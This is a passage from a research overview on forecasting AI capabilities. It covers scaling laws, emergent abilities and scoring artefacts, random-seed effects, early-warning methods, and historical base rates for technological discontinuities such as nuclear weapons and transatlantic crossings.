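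Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points by giving the model expert-written solutions and measuring how well it predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step. They tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, though, and the ten benchmarks did not include hard reasoning tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar gain from training a neural network to extrapolate scores. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped scaling laws.

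### Predicting scores from other scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares 77 existing public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. Benchmark scores tended to rise and fall together across these models. A single number for general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers explained about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families reached much higher ability than others with the same compute.

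They then fitted S-curves to predict performance on harder tasks from these three numbers. They fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 larger ones. The predictions were much closer than those based on compute alone. In a separate test on tasks that require many actions in a row, the method predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models.

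Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions remained accurate on tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. This is better evidence than a backtest, but the formulas require the new model's scores on standard benchmarks. Most forecasters want to predict the performance of models that do not exist yet. They would also have to predict those benchmark scores from compute, and the differences between model families make that hard.

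### Tasks that do not follow the curve

These successes could reflect a favourable choice of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

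That percentage is the failure rate in one set of experiments and may not hold in others. Lourie and colleagues compared the results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study and found that the pattern sometimes changed with the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models covered too small a range of losses.

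The text used to measure loss matters too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner on a reading-comprehension task than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), other research has found that loss does correspond to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. That helps a company forecast its own next model, but it is much less useful to an outsider comparing companies that train on different data. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on web text, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match) with the models' scores on reasoning benchmarks.

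Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, identified eleven such tasks using models of up to 280 billion parameters. A forecaster who extended those trends would have expected even larger models to do worse still.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested this with PaLM models trained on up to five times more compute. Scores fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. The paper attributes the U-shaped curves to distractors, which are easier tasks that resemble the real ones. For example, a small model might guess at a question containing "not", a medium-sized one might answer it as if the "not" were missing, and a large one might answer it correctly. While scores are still falling, the curve doesn't show that they will recover.

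*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on three of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM models still scored below the small ones. It also describes a task on which models improved with size and then got worse. That task tested whether a model would ignore instructions hidden in the text it was given. GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, but the paper leaves open whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the older models.

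Reversals also occur within ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 of 1,485 problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion, by 66% to 42% on average. Part of that gap comes from selecting problems on which small models did better. Still, a benchmark's total score can rise smoothly as models grow while results on nearly 8% of its questions fall.

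### The best score for a given amount of compute

Two models with the same pretraining compute can now score very differently, because companies do so much further training after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore predict what a good developer could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of the average result. Their "capability boundary" is the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed. They fitted it as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, using thousands of open-weight models and six benchmarks. At 10^24 operations, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

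To test whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because only 2% of models were meant to be above the curve and it allows anything from none to 4%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute helped modestly.

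The boundary moved most in mathematics, where newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than it predicted. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of that rise may come from longer training, since models of the same size can be trained with very different amounts of compute. But a forecaster who had treated the early mathematics boundary as a limit for small models would have been badly wrong.

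The main tests covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show how well a boundary holds over a few months, not whether it extends to larger models. Zhang and colleagues also checked about 2,400 additional models released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This test is lenient because a boundary that is too high would also pass it.

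The smooth-scaling rule has *held with changed parameters* for averages over many tasks, with prediction errors of several points when compute grows about tenfold. It has *failed* as a general rule for single tasks, although it works on some large benchmarks when the training recipe stays the same. Predictions from compute alone are *not fairly tested* for long, open-ended work by AI agents.

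## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

Performance on a single task is hardest to predict when every small model scores at chance. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

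One example is a set of short arithmetic problems: adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved only at about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters).

Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, then did better than guessing without the major changes they had proposed. A forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier results that the whole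 approach could not do the task.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train their models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain the gap.

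### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Improving from 50% to 90% per step eliminates four fifths of the model's errors on individual steps, but its score rises from about 0.1% to 35%, so it still fails most questions. Improving from 90% to 99% per step then raises its score to about 90%.

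The same arithmetic shows how a smooth scaling law can produce an abrupt change in score. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability it gave to the correct token, so p = e^(−loss) and p^10 = e^(−10 × loss). The table assumes, for illustration, that loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in a ten-token answer | Answers with no mistakes |
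|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.5 | 61% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress from the start. Counting perfect answers can hide the early progress, because the smallest model would get only about one in 3,000 questions entirely right, and a test of a few hundred would probably record zero. Gaps between model sizes make the improvement look even more sudden. A researcher who tested only the 100-million-parameter and 100-billion-parameter models would report a jump from 0% to 37% perfect answers.

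Scores on multiple-choice questions can rise suddenly because of a cut-off, even though the questions have no chain of steps. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Suppose the height of the athlete's jumps varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. About 2% of jumps clear the hurdle when the average is 90 centimetres, half when it is 100, and about 98% when it is 110. The success rate rises sharply even though the athlete improves steadily.

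### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3-family models, including the InstructGPT versions, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the models' scores jumped on answers of four or five digits. They then re-scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an output into the right answer), and the jump became a smooth improvement.

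They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some exactly right, more often than chance would predict. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as expected from multiplying the probabilities of getting each token right, although errors in real answers are not fully independent.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified by hand. One of the two gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use these two metrics. If most do, the two would account for most of the claimed jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect.

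Re-scoring is better evidence because it holds the outputs fixed. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and re-scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each option. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also warn that some jumps on BIG-Bench will appear by luck, because with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, it has nearly 90,000 combinations.

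For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score rose abruptly. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network labelled every image in a group correctly.

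These image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real emergent abilities. They could not re-score PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because outsiders had no access to those models.

### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps by plotting scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

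Scores improved steadily from the beginning on eight of the twelve benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

The flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without any gain in ability. A model that puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. A model that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Du and colleagues found that the models' scores were no better than 0.75 until loss reached the threshold. Some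 of LaMDA's smooth progress under the Brier score could therefore reflect less overconfidence rather than more ability.

Other experiments support parts of this result. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by probability. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied small models that had to recall and continue earlier number sequences. Models of different sizes gained each ability at about the same loss, except that the smallest gained one of them at a slightly higher loss.

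Du and colleagues found evidence that improvement starts suddenly, but scores then climbed gradually once loss had passed the threshold. They did not report a smoother score for GSM8K, so all-or-nothing marking may explain some of the flat stretch in its results. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so another developer cannot use it as a warning level.

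A forecaster who knew a loss threshold in advance could use scaling laws to predict when a model would reach it. But the forecaster can't locate the threshold from scores that are still at chance. Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models past it, and they note that larger models may or may not have further thresholds.

### When every step really has to be right

A smoother score can also measure something other than what a user needs. A program with one wrong line may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, because one mistake can make every later step wrong. If a model's reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, a user with ten-step tasks sees a real change, because the model goes from failing most of them to completing most of them.

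Whether the jump is an artefact therefore depends on what the forecast is about. Edit distance is the better score for judging whether the model changed abruptly inside, but predicting when software companies will be able to rely on the model requires the all-or-nothing score, which will probably rise steeply.

A forecaster could in principle predict the reliability of each step and multiply the results to get the reliability of the whole task, but small errors compound. If the forecast for each step is 95% and the true rate is 90%, the forecast for ten steps is about 60% and the true rate is about 35%. Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

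A smooth curve is also much easier to find after a jump than before it. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell in small models while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Nearly all graphs of emergence show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds at each size, keeping everything else the same. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data.

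For their main task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the training runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did those runs' average score. In a similar counting task, the researchers could produce either an abrupt curve or a nearly straight one from the same experiment by selecting seeds.

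A simple example shows how this can mislead. Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many training runs at each size rises evenly, from 9% to 81%. A company that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%. It also has a 41% chance of seeing the ability appear and then vanish in a larger model.

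There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size than the visible jump. Models with too few layers or too little width never learned to add longer numbers, whatever the random seed. At three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on), a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. Most runs at that size still failed, so a researcher who did only one run at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

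To check that accuracy had not created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer. This score changes continuously, and it still showed two groups. Zhao and colleagues then ran two experiments closer to ordinary language:

- **Multiple-choice exams.** They took Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer at random, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU data, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split between scores near 0% and scores of 25% or more. The runs with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss on the correct answers.
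- **English grammar.** They trained small models to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, and harder test sentences showed which rule a model had learned. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

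Guessing gives 25% on the exam, so the runs in the upper group had mainly learned to give a valid answer. Zhao and colleagues believe this skill also explains the jump on MMLU in general. If so, the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found may partly reflect when models learn the exam's format rather than its content.

Random variation may also explain some of the U-shaped curves that other researchers found on inverse-scaling tasks. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered over some ranges of model size, but it never fell when only successful runs were counted.

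Nobody knows how common such splits are in the largest models, because training even one is expensive. Evidence from ordinary pretraining is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty runs of small language models and found that benchmark results were largely stable across seeds, with some outliers. But averages over many questions can be stable even when individual skills vary between runs, and the models in that study were far smaller than any leading model.

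### Sudden change within one training run

A graph of emergence across scale compares finished models. Researchers also see abrupt changes when they test one model repeatedly during its training, and these are easy to confuse with emergence across scale.

The best-known case is grokking. Barak describes an experiment by Power and colleagues, who trained a network to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network soon answered the training problems perfectly, but its accuracy on new problems stayed near chance until much later in training, when it rose quickly to nearly 100%. The network's size never changed, so grokking is not evidence that larger models gain abilities suddenly.

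A sudden improvement can also follow a long period of hidden progress. Barak and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a particular set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The error dropped abruptly, but the networks' weights on the relevant bits had already been growing gradually.

Something similar happens in language models when induction heads form. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in one set of models. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, so their finished models are all well past this change, and comparing them would show no jump.

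*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects changes during training with changes across model size. The study used Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared at a different point in each run, usually earlier in larger models. All ten runs learned the task at sizes of 160 million parameters or more, but some runs of smaller models never did.

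The probability of the correct answer typically jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, 1,000 steps later in a run of 143,000. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy from just before it. This produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the bottleneck was learning where to direct attention. But they used a single question for each main test, so their results concern very narrow skills.

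A threshold in model size may also result from how long the models were trained. Suppose an ability appears after 200 billion tokens of training in a small model and after 50 billion in a large one. If the developer stops training both at 100 billion, only the large model will have the ability. If both were trained past 200 billion, the small model would have it too, and the threshold would move to a smaller size.

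### Attempts to forecast emergence early

Snell and colleagues tried to predict emergence from models that still score at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models leave chance level at a higher loss, which weaker models can already reach, and more examples move the point further. The method measures this point for several amounts of data and fits a curve:

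E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve with OpenLLaMA models of 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value. The method predicted successfully from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

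A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by that much would take about ten times more compute. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if it missed the required compute by a large factor, although many of the actual errors were much smaller. The test was also a backtest, meaning that it used results that already existed.

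Every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. In their one forecast beyond existing models, Snell and colleagues predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Other researchers try to predict when an ability will appear during a training run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula that predicts the timing from the batch size, the length of text a model processes at once and the amount of repetition in the data. The formula predicts the same timing for every random seed.

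Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when induction would appear in each seed separately. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language and watched for a simpler component that induction requires, an attention head that looks at the previous token. This head appeared a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, before induction did. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

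Howe then publicly committed to the rule and tested it on new training runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new language. The rule gave no false alarms in runs designed so that induction could not develop.

The rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, which used a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the warning sign appeared in all ten runs that could never learn induction. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour as well removed those false alarms. In the second, halving the learning rate made the gap between warning and ability 2.3 times longer. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, so that the ability is predicted to arrive at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning. The revised rule passed another test on five new runs.

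This testing is unusually strict, but it covers one simple ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. In Howe's separate study of 466 grokking runs, the forecasting system with the fewest false alarms under ordinary training no longer gave advance notice when the training method changed. This matters for monitoring real training because AI companies change their methods often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all other early-warning evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually find a signal after training and then look for it in saved copies of the model.

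All of these methods require someone to name the ability first, and they can miss gains from a new way of using a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scores on adding large numbers rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Early tests on small models might not have shown the benefit of this technique, since Wei and colleagues report that it beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters.

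### The verdict on sudden emergence

The sudden jump across model sizes on the arithmetic problems that Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored was a *measurement artefact*. The evidence from LaMDA also suggests an artefact, but it is weaker because the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. The general rule that new abilities appear abruptly with scale has *failed*, since many tasks improve steadily from the start.

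Some abilities do appear suddenly. On some benchmarks, scores stay at chance until the model's loss falls to a threshold, even under smoother scoring, and a model can gain a skill abruptly during a single training run. Chance-level scores from smaller models are therefore weak evidence that a larger model will also fail. Forecasters' ability to predict such changes in leading models is *not fairly tested*, because the successful forecasts so far concern small models and abilities that researchers had already seen emerge.

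## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trend?

Sudden gains in AI would be less surprising if they were common in other technologies. The record of other technologies also provides a baseline for testing the overhang rule. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

### Measuring a jump in years

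AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers choose a metric, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and collect its record values. At each new record, they judge whether earlier progress was closer to a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculate its average rate. They then work out how long the new progress would have taken at that rate and subtract the time that actually passed:

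Jump in years = (new record − previous record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous record

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the records.

Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example of a technology that jumped ahead of its trend. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found a material that worked at 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. Only one year had passed, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a jump of 140 years.

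AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth more. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

When the earlier trend was very slow, a jump can equal an enormous number of years of progress. The height of the tallest structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, or about 12 centimetres a century. Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser then added nearly 50 metres, equal to about 40,000 years of progress on a straight-line trend.

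Forecasters will also find fewer jumps if they use a trend curve that allows for accelerating growth. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it predicts infinite size at a fixed date. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

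### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the project's final count. Ten events caused large, robust jumps and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable. The ten large events were:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
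|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | The same | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
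| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| The 1987 superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |

Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic, and the cause is clearest for the flight. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed about four times faster than the quickest passenger liners. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of roughly 30 miles an hour. If it had had the range to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

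The telegraph also worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the ocean. In 1858 the first cable cut the delivery time for a short message from more than a week to hours. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic was bound to break the record for the fastest crossing by a wide margin. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can only go far by going fast. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, and the previous record, held by a plane, was 288 knots.

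In all three cases, a technology that had been developing elsewhere met a minimum requirement and overtook a slower rival. Grace argues that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. The record itself showed no sign of the jump beforehand. All-or-nothing scoring can similarly hide progress on AI benchmarks.

Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor were harder to foresee because they depended on new physics. Accepted theory had seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

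Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, for example, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times faster than before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who has just seen a jump shouldn't assume that progress will return to its old rate. After some jumps, though, progress stalled. Nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and the tallest pyramid kept its record for nearly four thousand.

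### How the search inflates the frequency

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. It describes this share as a loose upper bound, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then picked the cases that looked promising and had usable data.

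A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 40% of those but only 4% of the other 950. The researchers would receive 20 trends with a jump and 38 without, so 34% of their sample would contain a jump, compared with 5% of all the trends.

Missing records can also create apparent jumps. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts suspects it lacks data on earlier machines. The researchers also missed some jumps, because they studied many trends for only part of their history. Grace expects more work would correct many details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

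The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were not looking for jumps. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" discontinuity, including aviation, printing and the transistor.

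These were quick judgements, mostly made without measured trends. Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four out of 50, or 8%. Eight technologies on the list offer a small check on that guess, because AI Impacts had already studied them and found large, robust jumps in three. But it had chosen those eight because they looked promising, so a third may be too high for the rest. The list may also favour technologies that changed the world, which may have jumped more often than ordinary ones.

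### A jump in one measure can be absent from another

In 1940 no explosive was twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The best was 4,500 times as powerful by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. But early nuclear bombs do not seem to have made explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that explosive power equal to a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 from an early nuclear bomb, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development costs included. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920.

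The comparison is rough because the nuclear figures cover whole bombs and the TNT figure covers only the explosive. Still, early nuclear weapons don't seem to have made explosions much cheaper, let alone suddenly. The result might change again with a broader measure of cost, since one plane carrying a nuclear bomb could do as much damage as a large fleet carrying conventional ones.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is steadier on the measures people care about most. If many people are trying to improve something, they will find and use small improvements as these become available, which leaves fewer large ones to make. AI Impacts' trends fit this pattern. Its 16 "product features", which are useful but not a product's main purpose, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as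 the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of their jumps was large.

The difference may be exaggerated. At least 17 of the 73 jumps in product features came from two measures of warship size, and these jumps disappear if the trend is hyperbolic. Six trends are also a small sample.

Atlantic crossings also provide weak evidence that jumps are rarer when a record attracts more attention. Between 1841 and 1909, when liners competed for an award called the Blue Riband, AI Impacts found only one jump in passenger speed equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. After the first transatlantic flight in 1919, when the record attracted less attention, it found four more, each equal to around 20 years. But planes were also changing much faster than ships had, so attention may not explain the difference.

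Competition cannot smooth out an advance that nobody knows is possible. Grace notes that a few years before the first nuclear weapons, even physicists did not generally believe they were possible. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth spending a significant share of national income on. For AI, Grace's argument implies that scores on benchmarks where many developers compete should rise more steadily than skills that few are trying to improve, unless somebody discovers a very different method.

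The years-of-progress measure also doesn't work when a metric rises from zero. With no earlier progress, any gain would count as infinitely many years, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes these cases. They include some of the cases that interest AI forecasters most, such as the first system to solve any problem on a test where every earlier system scored zero.

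### Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018

Chess has one of the longest records in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another in thousands of games and rates them on the Elo scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%, whatever the players' level.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018, without a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Machines overtook the best human player in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a widely publicized match, but progress on the Swedish list remained regular. A forecaster could have expected machines to overtake the best human from steady improvement alone.

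The largest departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as it added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, to its list. Two other rating lists that kept the same hardware also recorded large jumps, but these were about 120 points smaller. The faster computer therefore seems to account for about 120 points of the jump, and better software for the rest. Running old and new programs on equal hardware would separate the two effects more cleanly.

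The steady chess record fits Grace's argument, since programmers were trying directly to win games. But AI Impacts measured only one other AI trend, in image recognition. The 2012 network AlexNet was just a few years ahead of that trend, which was very short. Two examples are too few to show that AI is less prone to jumps than other technologies.

### What the base rate means for a forecast of one to three years

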